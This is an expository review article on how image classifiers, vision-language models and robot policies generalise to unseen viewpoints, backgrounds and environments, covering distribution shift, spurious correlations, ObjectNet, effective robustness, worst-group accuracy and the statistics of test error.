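# Generalisation of machine vision to new viewpoints, backgrounds and environments

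## What counts as a new viewpoint, background or environment?

In machine vision, generalisation is the ability of a trained system to give correct answers on images it was not trained on. Systems tend to do this well when the new images resemble the training images, and worse when an object appears from an unfamiliar angle, in front of an unfamiliar background, or in a place where nobody collected training images. Developers can rarely train a system on exactly the conditions it will meet. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a study of how accuracy on familiar images relates to accuracy on unfamiliar ones, gives the examples of a kitchen robot that has to work in different homes and a car that has to drive in different cities.

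### Models, training and accuracy

The simplest vision system is a classifier. It takes the pixels of one image and scores each label on a fixed list, and the label with the highest score is its answer. The best-known list belongs to the ImageNet collection. According to *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024), ImageNet holds over a million images in 1,000 classes, many of them closely related animal species.

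A vision-language model takes in images and text. Some, such as OpenAI's CLIP, score how well a caption fits an image, so they can classify images once someone writes a caption for each label. Others answer questions about an image in sentences. A robot policy turns camera images, and often an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", into a sequence of small arm or gripper movements that continues until the attempt succeeds or fails. A vision-language-action model is a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model.

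Training works in roughly the same way for all of them. A program runs the model on examples with known correct outputs and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) in small steps to reduce the error. The correct output for a classifier is a label, and for a policy it is often the action that a human operator took while demonstrating the task. Developers then run the model on a test set of images that they kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of test images that the model gets right; robot researchers usually count successful attempts instead.

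Researchers usually make a test set by collecting many images, shuffling them and setting some aside. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a classic test for classifiers, whose handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST mixed the digits so that the training and test sets held a similar blend of writers. A good score therefore gives little information about performance on a different population of writers. Such a test set is in-distribution, meaning that the same kinds of image appear in it about as often as in training. *Accuracy on the Line* notes that a small error on such a set guarantees a small error only on further samples of exactly that kind. When the conditions behind the test images differ from those behind the training images, there is a distribution shift, and the test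 images are out-of-distribution.

### What goes into an image

A photograph depends on the object, on the way the object sits or stands (its pose), on the camera, on the light, on whatever lies behind and around the object, and on the place and time. Any of these that can change while the correct answer stays the same is a factor of variation. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, turn the idea into a formula:

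p(attributes, image) = p(attributes) × p(image | attributes)

The attributes are the label and all the other properties of the scene. The term p(attributes) gives how often each combination of attributes occurs, for instance a cow on sand at noon. The term p(image | attributes) describes how a combination turns into pixels. Wiles and colleagues assume that p(image | attributes) is the same in training and in testing, so a distribution shift is always a change in how often each combination occurs. This assumption can fail if the list of attributes is incomplete. If a hospital buys a different scanner, the same patient produces different pixels, so the assumption holds only if the scanner is one of the attributes.

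Viewpoint needs more than one number. For a camera that points at an object, azimuth is how far round the object the camera has gone, as if someone were walking round a statue. Elevation is how far above or below the object it is, distance is how far away, and roll is how far the camera tilts about its own line of sight. The textbook chapter *Camera Modeling and Calibration* gives the geometry for an idealised pinhole camera. A point that lies X to the side, Y up and Z in front of the camera lands in the image at

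x = f X / Z,  y = f Y / Z

where f is the focal length. Dividing by Z makes distant things small. In the chapter's worked case a chessboard 20 cm wide, about 31 cm from a phone camera, spans 2,002 pixels; at 62 cm it would span half as many. Moving closer is not quite the same as enlarging the picture, though. A longer lens increases f and magnifies every point alike, whereas a nearer camera magnifies the near parts of an object more than the far parts, so a mug's handle can look outsized.

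To find where a point P in the room lies relative to the camera, the chapter subtracts the camera's position T and then applies a rotation R that lines the room up with the camera's axes: R(P − T). The object can turn too. Let q be a point measured from the object's own centre, Q the object's rotation and S its position in the room. Then P = Qq + S, and the point's position relative to the camera is

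RQq + R(S − T)

So the object's shape in the image depends only on its orientation relative to the camera, RQ, and its position relative to the camera, R(S − T). Turning a chair 30 degrees clockwise on the spot gives the same values for both as moving the camera 30 degrees anticlockwise around it at the same distance, so the chair's outline falls on the same pixels.

Turning a chair and moving the camera around it can show the same side of the chair, but the rest of the picture usually differs. If the chair turns, the wall behind it stays where it was; if the camera moves, a window may replace the wall. The shading also differs, because turning the chair exposes a different side to a lamp in the corner, while moving the camera around a matt chair doesn't change the light and shadow on it. The two pictures are identical only in special cases, such as when the background is blank and the light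 moves with the camera. The same distinction applies to roll, since tilting the camera tilts the whole street, while an overturned bus lies on its side in an upright street.

"Background" covers everything in the frame apart from the object. "Environment" is a looser term, which Arjovsky and colleagues use for locations, times, measuring circumstances and experimental conditions. A new place changes several things at once, including the ground and the light, and perhaps also the height of the camera or the breed of the animal. Studies with camera traps, which automatically photograph wildlife at fixed sites, measure the combined effect of these changes.

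### New values and new combinations

A test image can be new because one of its properties never occurred in training, or because familiar properties occur together for the first time. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives the example of a training set in which every square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue. A green square would introduce a new value, since no training image contains green. A blue square is one of six held-out combinations of these shapes and colours, since squares and blue shapes both occur in training but never in the same image.

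That training set also lets a model name every shape correctly from colour alone. The rules "four equal sides" and "red" fit the images equally well, and more data of the same kind would not change this.

Wiles and colleagues distinguish three kinds of shift. In a spurious correlation, two attributes are correlated in training but independent in the test. In low-data drift, a value of an attribute is rare in training but common in the test, as when training includes only a handful of red shapes among thousands of others. Unseen data shift is the extreme case, in which the value has probability zero in training and more than zero in the test. For this shift, they also require training to contain at least two values of the attribute. A model trained on images in a single colour would have no evidence that colour is irrelevant to shape, so it could not reasonably be expected to handle a second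 colour.

The line between old and new is less sharp for viewpoints, because angles are continuous. If the training photographs show a mug every 10 degrees from 0 to 90, a test at 35 degrees is technically new but falls between two trained angles, while a test at 150 degrees is well outside the training range. If training contained bowls from above and mugs only from the side, a mug from directly above may be a held-out combination of object and viewpoint.

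Held-out combinations deserve separate attention because no dataset can include every combination. Even modest numbers, such as 1,000 classes, 12 azimuths, 5 elevations and 50 sorts of background, give three million combinations, while ImageNet has only a million or so training images. A useful model therefore has to handle combinations missing from its training data. The two kinds of failure also suggest different causes. A model that fails on a new value may have lacked the information it needed, while one that fails on a new pairing of familiar values has probably linked two factors that it should have kept separate.

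### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 photographs of cows, 950 on grass and 50 on sand, and 1,000 of camels, 950 on sand and 50 on grass. A rule that ignores the animal and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand gets 1,900 of the 2,000 images right, or 95%. It also scores about 95% on a test set drawn at random from the same source. If the test set instead has 95% of the cows on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, the rule scores 5%. If each animal is split evenly between grass and sand, it scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

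Suppose another rule uses the animal's shape and is right 93% of the time wherever the animal stands. It scores lower than the background rule on the ordinary test, so anyone choosing models by in-distribution accuracy would pick the background rule. They could not tell from the average that it is wrong about every cow on sand.

The example behind the numbers comes from a thought experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, in which a network trained on cows in pastures and camels in deserts fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches. It explains a mechanism but includes no measurements. Real networks can use both the animal and the background, so one should not expect a drop as large as 95% to 5%.

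According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), training can settle on the background instead of the animal because background colour is a very easy signal to use, and relying on it barely raises the training error. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) recreates this problem with numbers instead of pictures. Its background signal agrees with the animal 95%, 97% or 99% of the time, depending on the environment, and the animal's signal is scaled down to a hundredth of the background's.

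Such a link between a cue and a label is a spurious correlation, which Arjovsky and colleagues define as one we do not expect to hold in future as it held in the past. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on the intended use. Grass is good evidence of a cow if the task is to sort photographs from one dairy valley. Arjovsky and colleagues also suggest detecting spurious correlations by comparing sources. If cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the link varies between known sources and may well fail in an unknown one. Shuffling the two collections together removes the information needed to detect this variation.

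### How the problem came to light

Later work keeps returning to *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011), which trained recognisers on one dataset and tested them on others. By its own account, virtually no paper had done this before. Torralba and Efros used six datasets and trained a "car" classifier on each, with 500 pictures that contained a car and 2,000 that did not. They measured average precision rather than accuracy. Average precision is high when a classifier ranks the pictures with cars above those without. The classifiers averaged 53.4% on their own dataset and 27.5% on the other five, but the drop varied widely. Training on Caltech-101, a collection of 101 object categories, gave 96.9% on Caltech-101 itself and 26.7% on the other datasets, while training on PASCAL VOC gave 35.2% and 32.6%.

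Such comparisons can easily mislead, because changing the dataset also changes the difficulty of the test. In their results for "person", the classifier trained on PASCAL scored 20.7% on PASCAL and an average of 27.1% on the other datasets. The average was higher because two of those datasets, Caltech-101 and MSRC, were easy. The classifier scored around 50% on both, but only between 11% and 14% on the remaining three.

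Part of the loss had to do with viewpoint and choice of subject. Torralba and Efros found that the cars most typical of Caltech-101 were mostly shown from the side, those of ImageNet were mostly racing cars, and those of PASCAL were mostly shown from unusual angles. They called the tendency to photograph things in similar ways capture bias. For example, a web search for "mug" returned mugs with the handle almost always on the right. They also worried about what datasets leave out. Because all boats in photographs are on water, a classifier trained without many pictures of empty rivers and lakes can identify boat pictures from the water alone.

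They also trained a classifier to tell which of 12 datasets an image came from, a test they called "Name That Dataset". It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. That work predated deep learning, but datasets could still be told apart when Liu and He repeated the test with three huge web collections and a modern network. The network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, against 33.3% for guessing.

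Researchers disagree about how much of that reflects differences in what the images show. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) attribute much of it to image size. The collections differ in their original resolutions, and resizing every image to one standard size leaves faint traces of the original. When they gave three trained networks meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, the networks classified roughly 75% to 83% of them as coming from DataComp, the collection in which that size is most common. They then grouped the real images by content, without using the dataset names, and the groups matched the true sources only 46.95% of the time. That figure probably understates the difference in content, since images fall into groups for many reasons unrelated to their source. A simple classifier trained on the same content features, with the dataset names as labels,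 reached 66.91%, though traces of resolution may have helped it.

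## How can a test isolate one change from the others?

The comparisons by Torralba and Efros changed the cameras, the subjects and the difficulty of the images at once. To measure the effect of the background alone, a researcher would need two pictures of the same object that differ only in the background. Such pairs are hard to get, and most methods of producing them also alter something else.

### Six kinds of test

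In a staged test, people photograph objects following instructions, for instance to show a chair on its side in a kitchen, seen from above. The instructions vary the pose, room and angle while the label stays the same. ObjectNet is a well-known collection of this kind. The photographs are real, but the photographers also use their own cameras, lamps and chairs, so a comparison with web photographs measures the combined effect of all these differences. If the instructions assign angles at random, comparing angles within the staged set measures the effect of the angle.

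Cut-and-paste composites give tighter control over the object. Software cuts the object out along its outline and pastes it onto another background, which preserves its pose and viewpoint. But the pasted object may have a visible edge, be lit from the wrong direction or be the wrong size for the scene, and a model may fail because of those flaws instead of the background.

To separate the effect of a mismatched background from the effect of pasting, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) compared composites with other composites in *How Far Is Too Far?*. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes and pasted in objects from other classes, some closely related to the original and some very different. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower, depending on the model, for the least similar pairings than for the most similar. The decline remained in all 35 models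 after statistical controls for the object's placement and size and, in a separate sample, for breaks along the pasted edge. The gap between an untouched photograph and a composite is harder to interpret because it may include the effect of the pasting itself. Researchers using a set of composites called ImageNet-9 also compare composites with each other. They measure the background gap, which is accuracy on objects with backgrounds from their own class minus accuracy on the same objects with random backgrounds.

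In rendered scenes, such as those of 3DB and PUG, a researcher can turn the camera by 10 degrees and leave every lamp and wall where it was. Such a test can show that the turn caused an error in the rendering, but not that the same turn would cause as many errors in photographs, because a rendered mug may not look quite like a photographed one. If the test uses only a few 3D models per class, the result may also depend on one unusual mug.

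An image-editing model can instead alter a real photograph on instruction, for example by moving a cow to a beach. Only the background should change, but the model may also repaint part of the cow. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a check for edits to single objects. Software outlines the region to be edited, then checks that the image changed enough inside the outline and little outside it. For a background test, the software would need to outline the object and check for little change inside the outline and enough change outside it.

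The check also has to catch edits that change the right answer. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) tests this by pasting in a bird of the other class to see whether the audit wrongly accepts the edit. An edit that passes a good check supports the same kind of conclusion as a composite.

In all these designs, the researcher chooses the change in advance. In a worst-case search, the model's errors determine which images go into the test. A program may move a virtual camera around an object until it finds views on which the model fails, called "adversarial viewpoints", or a researcher may collect many photographs and keep those that a classifier gets wrong. The true label should stay fixed, while anything else may vary within the limits of the search. Such a test can show that failures exist and how bad they are, but not how often a user would meet them.

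Selecting the images a model gets wrong also selects mislabelled images. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet's validation images, which other researchers had relabelled by hand. Of all the images, 11.1% had a wrong label. Of those that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% were mislabelled, and only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. Human checking may remove many of these errors. For ImageNet-A, people picked out the clear images from photographs that ResNet-50, a standard network, had got wrong. Guo estimates that 10% of that set's labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet itself.

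Splitting data by place needs no artificial pictures. A researcher trains a model on photographs from some camera traps and tests it on photographs from others, as in part of the WILDS collection. Only the task and the list of labels stay fixed. The new sites may also be harder, with more night pictures or more distant animals, so part of a drop in performance may come from difficulty rather than novelty. To check, the researcher can train another model on images from the new sites (matched training data) and test both models on the same unseen images from those sites. The split measures the total effect of moving to new sites, which matters to anyone installing the system, but it cannot separate the effects of individual changes.

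### Two changes at once

Suppose a researcher can control both background and viewpoint, and tests one classifier on the same objects in all four conditions. The accuracies here are invented:

| | Usual viewpoint | Changed viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background | 90% | 70% |
| Changed background | 80% | 45% |

Changing the background costs 10 points at the usual viewpoint and 25 at the changed one. The main effect of the background is the average of these costs:

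[(90 − 80) + (70 − 45)] / 2 = 17.5 points

The main effect of the viewpoint is

[(90 − 70) + (80 − 45)] / 2 = 27.5 points

The interaction is the extra cost of one change when the other is present:

(70 − 45) − (90 − 80) = 15 points

If the separate losses of 10 and 20 points added up, the model would score 60% with both changes. It scores 45%, perhaps because it relies on the background when it doesn't recognise the object from an odd angle. Testing only one change at a time would miss this extra 15-point loss. Comparing only the 90% with the 45% would show the total loss, but not how much came from each change or from their combination.

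*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* found that several shifts together usually did more harm than one. But when a hard shift was combined with easier ones, the hard one tended to dominate and the total difficulty hardly rose.

### Absolute and relative drops

Let a₁ be a model's accuracy on the ordinary test and a₂ its accuracy under the shift. The two simplest measures are

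absolute drop = a₁ − a₂

relative drop = (a₁ − a₂) / a₁

Absolute and relative drops in accuracy can rank the same two models in opposite order. If model A goes from 90% to 70%, it loses 20 points, or 22% of its accuracy. If model B goes from 50% to 35%, it loses 15 points, or 30% of its accuracy. Model B therefore has the smaller absolute drop but the larger relative drop. Model A is still the better choice under the shifted conditions because it is right twice as often.

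Both measures mislead near the ends of the scale. Guessing between two equally common labels scores about 50%, so a fall from 55% to 50% looks small even though the model now does no better than guessing, which is called a floor effect. A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that a model scores 99% with or without the change. The change then looks harmless, although it might lower the score on harder objects.

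ImageNet-A has such a floor. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing among its 200 classes. For stronger models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. Comparing two weak models on ImageNet-A would therefore reveal almost nothing about their robustness, and the rapid gains of stronger models partly reflect how its makers chose the images.

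### Effective robustness

Models that do better on ordinary images usually do better on shifted ones as well. Taori and colleagues wanted to separate this general improvement from robustness proper, so they measured how far a model's accuracy under shift exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts. They first converted each accuracy into a logit, the logarithm of the odds of being right:

logit(a) = ln[a / (1 − a)]

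This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. They then fitted a straight line to standard models, meaning models trained on ImageNet alone without any special step for robustness:

logit(β(a₁)) = m × logit(a₁) + c

Here m and c are the slope and intercept of the line, and β(a₁) is the predicted accuracy under shift. Effective robustness is the distance above the prediction, converted back to ordinary accuracy:

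ρ = a₂ − β(a₁)

Taori and colleagues compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under shift with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate under shift, but it loses 14 points and the first loses only 5. If the fitted line has m = 1 and c = −ln 2, the shift halves a typical model's odds of being correct. The first model's odds would then fall from 4:1 to 2:1, which is a predicted accuracy of 66.7%. Its actual accuracy is 75%, so its effective robustness is +8.3 points. The second model's odds would fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, a predicted accuracy of 81.8%, so its effective robustness is −5.8 points.

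Effective robustness can also rank models differently from the absolute drop. On the same line, a model that falls from 98% to 94% loses only 4 points but lies 2.1 points below its prediction, while one that falls from 50% to 40% loses 10 points but lies 6.7 points above its prediction. The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. In the two-factor example, changing the background divides the odds by 2.25 at the usual viewpoint and by 2.85 at the changed one. If the factor had stayed at 2.25, accuracy with both changes would have been about 51%, so roughly 9 of the 15 points of interaction come from measuring in percentage points.

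Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, 78 of them standard. The line fitted the results almost perfectly for ImageNetV2, a new set of images collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure, and nearly as well for ObjectNet. Most methods meant to increase robustness left models close to the line. More varied training data helped in several cases, but the largest gain they report for ImageNetV2 among high-accuracy models was 2.1 points. A network trained on 300 million images lay slightly below the line.

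In the same study, effective robustness to artificial corruptions such as noise and blur barely predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.24. Rendered scenes and composites differ from blurred photographs, but this result is a good reason to check any artificial test against real images.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that CLIP models achieved high effective robustness, exceeding the limits seen in 2020. The size of their training set alone cannot explain this, because training on random subsets of the data lowers a model's accuracy without moving it off the line that relates standard accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift.

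Training can move a model above the line and still lower its accuracy under shift. Taori and colleagues found that networks trained to resist tiny malicious changes to pixels lay 6.7 points above the line on average in a test with neighbouring video frames. For ResNet-50 networks, however, this training lowered accuracy under shift (a₂) by an average of 8.5 points. They therefore also report relative robustness, the change in a₂ caused by a training method. A good method should improve both relative robustness and the model's position relative to the line.

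The result also depends on which test set is treated as the ordinary one. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of web photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when the ordinary test was ImageNet, and the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was drawn from YFCC. Each kind of model scores lower on an ordinary test drawn from the other's training source. That lowers the accuracy predicted for it on the shifted test, so its actual accuracy looks better than expected.

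### Worst-group accuracy and Waterbirds

All of these measures start from an average, which can hide failures such as the cows on sand. Worst-group accuracy avoids this by dividing the test into groups, usually one for each combination of label and condition, and taking the lowest score:

worst-group accuracy = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ)

where a₁ to aₖ now stand for the accuracies on the k groups.

The usual example is Waterbirds, a set of composite images introduced by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs, pasted them onto water or forest backgrounds, and trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, about 95% of each kind had the matching background, and only 56 images showed a waterbird on land. In the test set, which has 5,794 images according to *Peel, Don't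 Whack*, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so there are enough examples of the rare combinations to measure the network's accuracy on them.

An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but its accuracy on its worst group was 60.0%. Sagawa and colleagues weighted the average by each group's share of the training images, so it estimates accuracy where most birds appear against their usual backgrounds. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so a model could get 40% of them wrong and lose less than half a percentage point from this average. The network had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so it had apparently memorised these exceptions without learning a rule that worked for new ones.

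Sagawa and colleagues then used group DRO, which trains the network to reduce the error of whichever group is doing worst. On its own, it raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9%. Adding a strong penalty on large parameters raised it to 84.6%, and stopping after one pass through the data raised it to 86.0%. Both additions keep the network from fitting the training images perfectly. With ordinary training, stopping that early left worst-group accuracy at 6.7%, although average accuracy was 93.8%.

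These results are now mainly of historical interest. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports 93.6% on the worst group with a much larger network, and a comparison in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 91.4% for group DRO itself.

Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that researchers have defined. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a Waterbirds minority group, worst-group accuracy fell notably for most of the methods tested. Small groups also make the measure noisy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that if a minority group has only two samples, a long search over training settings may select a model that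 classified both correctly by chance.

### How many images are enough?

A different sample of test images would have given a slightly different score. The standard error describes the typical size of this variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a share p of correct answers in n independent trials:

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

If a robot succeeds in 140 of 200 attempts, its observed success rate p is 0.7 and the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 64% to 76%. Another robot that succeeds in 74% of its own 200 attempts may be no better.

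For a difference between two conditions, it helps to test the same objects in both. Some objects are easy on any background and others hard on any background, and pairing removes most of that variation from the comparison. Miller writes about two language models that answer the same questions, but the algebra also applies to one vision model with two backgrounds, A and B:

variance of the difference = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

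The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the model tends to be right about the same objects in both conditions. If the conditions use separate sets of objects, there is no covariance to subtract. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the variance of the difference between the two scores could shrink to zero if they were perfectly correlated.

Suppose a classifier recognises 160 of 200 objects on their usual backgrounds and 140 of the same objects on changed ones. It gets 28 objects right only on the usual background and 8 only on the changed one. Accuracy differs by 10 percentage points. If each condition had used a separate set of 200 objects, the standard error of this difference would be √[(0.16 + 0.21) / 200], or 4.3 points. Because the results are paired, with a covariance of 0.10, the standard error is √[(0.37 − 0.20) / 200], or 2.9 points. An unpaired test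 would need about 435 objects in each condition to match that precision.

Estimating an interaction precisely takes even more data than estimating a main effect. With 200 separate images in each cell of the two-factor example, the standard error is 3.0 points for each main effect and 5.9 points for the interaction.

All these calculations assume that the trials, or pairs of trials, are independent. Frames from one camera trap aren't independent, because they share the same trees, and neither are photographs of one mug, which share its handle. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one language test. In the extreme case where all images from a site succeed or fail together, 200 images from 10 sites carry no more information than 10 independent ones. The standard error of a 70% score would then be 14.5 points instead of 3.2.

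## What do staged photographs and rendered scenes show?

Web photographs mostly show chairs upright and teapots from the side. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet*, a test set without these patterns. They paid people to photograph objects at home and used an app to tell each person which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera.

### How workers took the ObjectNet photographs

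The workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The app offered each of them ten kinds of object, and they picked one they had at home or asked for ten more. It described the object in a few words but usually showed no picture, so that workers would not look for a typical example. It then specified a random combination of room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), camera position (from above, at 45 degrees or from the side) and rotation (one of 50 spread over all directions).

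An animation showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning from its usual position to the requested one. The box then stayed on the phone's screen while the worker lined up the object with it and took the picture. Workers matched the requested rotation to within about 20 degrees. Some propped the object up and others held it, so hands appear in many of the pictures.

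Barbu and colleagues threw out about 48% of the 95,824 photographs that 5,982 workers sent in. In 23% of the photographs, workers who lacked the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen, which models classify very easily. Another 20% came from workplaces where many Mechanical Turk workers shared the same backgrounds. The remaining 50,000 images cover 313 classes, with about 160 images in each. All the objects are household items that one person can safely move, so the set has mugs, hammers and shoes but no cars, beds or live animals.

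Barbu and colleagues released the test without a training set, and the licence forbids using the images to adjust a model's parameters. Each image also has a red border one pixel wide, so that copies can be recognised if they turn up in training data. Users remove the border just before testing.

### The original drop, and newer models

ObjectNet has 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet, so researchers can test an ImageNet classifier on those classes without retraining it. Barbu and colleagues tested six networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018). Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The drop was about as large when any of a network's five best guesses counted as correct. Newer networks did better on both sets, but the gap hardly shrank. People did much better than the networks. In a preliminary test,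 seven annotators named the objects in the pictures correctly about 95% of the time.

Those six networks had learned from ImageNet, but many newer models learn from captioned images. *Perception Encoder* (2025) presents a family of such models from Meta. They learn contrastively, by matching each picture with its own caption and not with the captions of other pictures. Meta's researchers then refined them with video data. The paper reports a "zero-shot" average of 86.6% on ImageNet robustness tests, meaning that the model had no further training for those tests. The average pools several test sets, so it does not show how large the gap on ObjectNet remains.

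A high score from such a model doesn't show that it can handle angles that were missing from its training data, because the captioned web pictures it was trained on probably include some chairs on their sides and pans in bathrooms. ObjectNet's licence is meant to keep its own images out of training, but it doesn't cover other people's photographs of upturned chairs.

### How much of the drop came from clutter?

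ImageNet pictures usually show one object close up, while ObjectNet pictures often show several, with only one labelled. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that this tests detection (finding where the objects are) as well as recognition (naming one of them). If a photograph labelled "hammer" also shows a desk lamp, a network that labels it "lamp" is marked wrong even though the lamp is there.

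Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images of the 113 shared classes and tested six networks on only the contents of the boxes. When he ran the networks with his own code, accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher on the boxes than on the full images. For bananas, it rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. The gain was only 10 to 15 points over the full-image scores that Barbu and colleagues had published, because those scores were higher than Borji's. He suggested that they had used test-time augmentation, which combines a network's predictions for several altered copies of an image.

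On the published figures, the boxes therefore removed roughly a quarter to a third of the drop. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, also considered a more generous case, in which boxes would add 30 points to the best published results and leave a gap of at least 15 points. The boxed images later became ObjectNet_D, a test for object detectors described in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022).

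Even this smaller estimate may overstate the role of clutter. Cropping also enlarges the object, and the person who draws the box already knows the answer, which gives the network help it would not have in use. The comparison used uncropped ImageNet pictures, and cropping might have raised those scores too. Barbu and colleagues describe their objects as largely centred and rarely hidden, and many of their backgrounds as not especially cluttered. Borji thought ObjectNet was more cluttered than ImageNet but acknowledged in 2020 that he had not measured this.

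The drop was equally large when networks were allowed five guesses, which also suggests that clutter did not explain all of it, since a network could name the lamp and still have four guesses left for the hammer. Borji replied that all five guesses might name other things in the room.

He also checked whether isolated objects are easier to recognise only because ImageNet networks were trained on similar images. He trained three ResNet-18 networks on ten classes from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes: one on full images, one on objects cropped to their bounding boxes and one on objects cut out along their outlines. Each was tested on the kind of input it was trained on, and they scored 66.9%, 78% and 80.3% respectively. Isolation therefore helped even when training and testing matched. The advantage of cut-outs over boxes is less certain, because it amounts to only seven of the 300 test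 images.

Some errors on ObjectNet may come from the images or labels rather than the network. Borji found pictures with wrong labels, a pet food container identifiable only by reading the packaging, and shovels and trays that people struggle to recognise. He gives examples but no count, so the share of the remaining gap due to such pictures is unknown.

### Can ObjectNet explain an error?

If a network fails to recognise an upside-down kettle on a bathroom floor, ObjectNet can't show whether the rotation or the bathroom caused the failure, because the instructions did not require a matching picture of the same kettle upright.

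Because the app assigned the conditions at random, a difference in average accuracy between kitchens and bedrooms should come from the rooms. The conditions aren't perfectly balanced, because some rotations are hard to achieve and discarding half of the photographs may have affected the balance. Changing the room also changes several things at once, including the light, the surfaces and the clutter, since workers chose where in the room to put the object.

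Barbu and colleagues examined the effects of room, camera position and rotation separately for ResNet-152. For each class, they ranked the rooms by the model's accuracy, then averaged the accuracies at each rank across all classes. They did the same for camera positions and rotations. The gap between best and worst was about 15 points for rooms, 15 for camera positions and 20 for rotations. They concluded that these factors explain much of the drop in accuracy, and that keeping only the better conditions mostly restores accuracy to the ImageNet level.

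Ranking exaggerates such effects, because it turns random variation into a gap. Suppose the room made no difference and the network recognised 30% of a class in every room. Each class has about 164 images, or 41 per room, so the standard error of a room's score would be

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 41) = 0.072, or 7.2 points

The highest of four such scores is on average about 2.06 standard errors, or 15 points, above the lowest, so chance alone could produce a gap as large as the one reported for rooms. For the three camera positions, by the same calculation, chance would account for about 10 of the reported 15 points. Chance probably contributes somewhat less than these estimates, since accuracy was below 5% for some classes and scores vary less near zero. The room may still matter, but this analysis can't show how much. Ranking the rooms on half of the images and measuring the gap on the other half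 would be fairer.

Barbu and colleagues gave a second argument that ObjectNet was hard because of the staging rather than the particular look of the photographs. As a one-time exception to their ban on training with ObjectNet, they retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the images. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with 8 training images per class, to 45% with 16 and to 50% with 64. Earlier research on 11 other datasets had found an average gain of about 37 points from 8 images per class. The gain of only 10 points on ObjectNet suggests that an unfamiliar style is not the only difficulty. But the earlier layers were left unchanged after ImageNet training, so the network could only recombine features it already computed. The experiment therefore does not show much about what a network could learn from such photographs if all its layers could change.

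### Turntables and a drone

An older way to study viewpoint is to put an object on a turntable and photograph it as it turns. The COIL collection has 72 pictures of each of its 100 objects, and ALOI has 72 of each of its 1,000. Such collections record the angle precisely but often have little variety within a class.

*OOWL500* (Leung, Ho and colleagues, 2021) replaced the turntable with a drone that cost about $200. The drone followed coloured tape around each object and hovered at eight stops, 45 degrees apart, taking 30 pictures at each. With 20 objects in each of 25 classes, this gave 120,000 images. Green screens hid the room, six ceiling lamps lit the object fairly evenly, and the team varied which wall the object's front faced so that the lighting could not reveal the angle. Because the drone wobbled, pictures from the same stop differ in blur, exposure and position.

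Leung and colleagues took three kinds of network pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on 23 classes that the two collections share. They used ImageNet images, OOWL500 images or both. The scores are averages over the three kinds of network, and the human scores are majority votes of three people:

| Further training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on OOWL500 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79% | 33% |
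| OOWL500 | 44% | 77% |
| Both | 76% | 78% |
| Human comparison | 88% | 87% |

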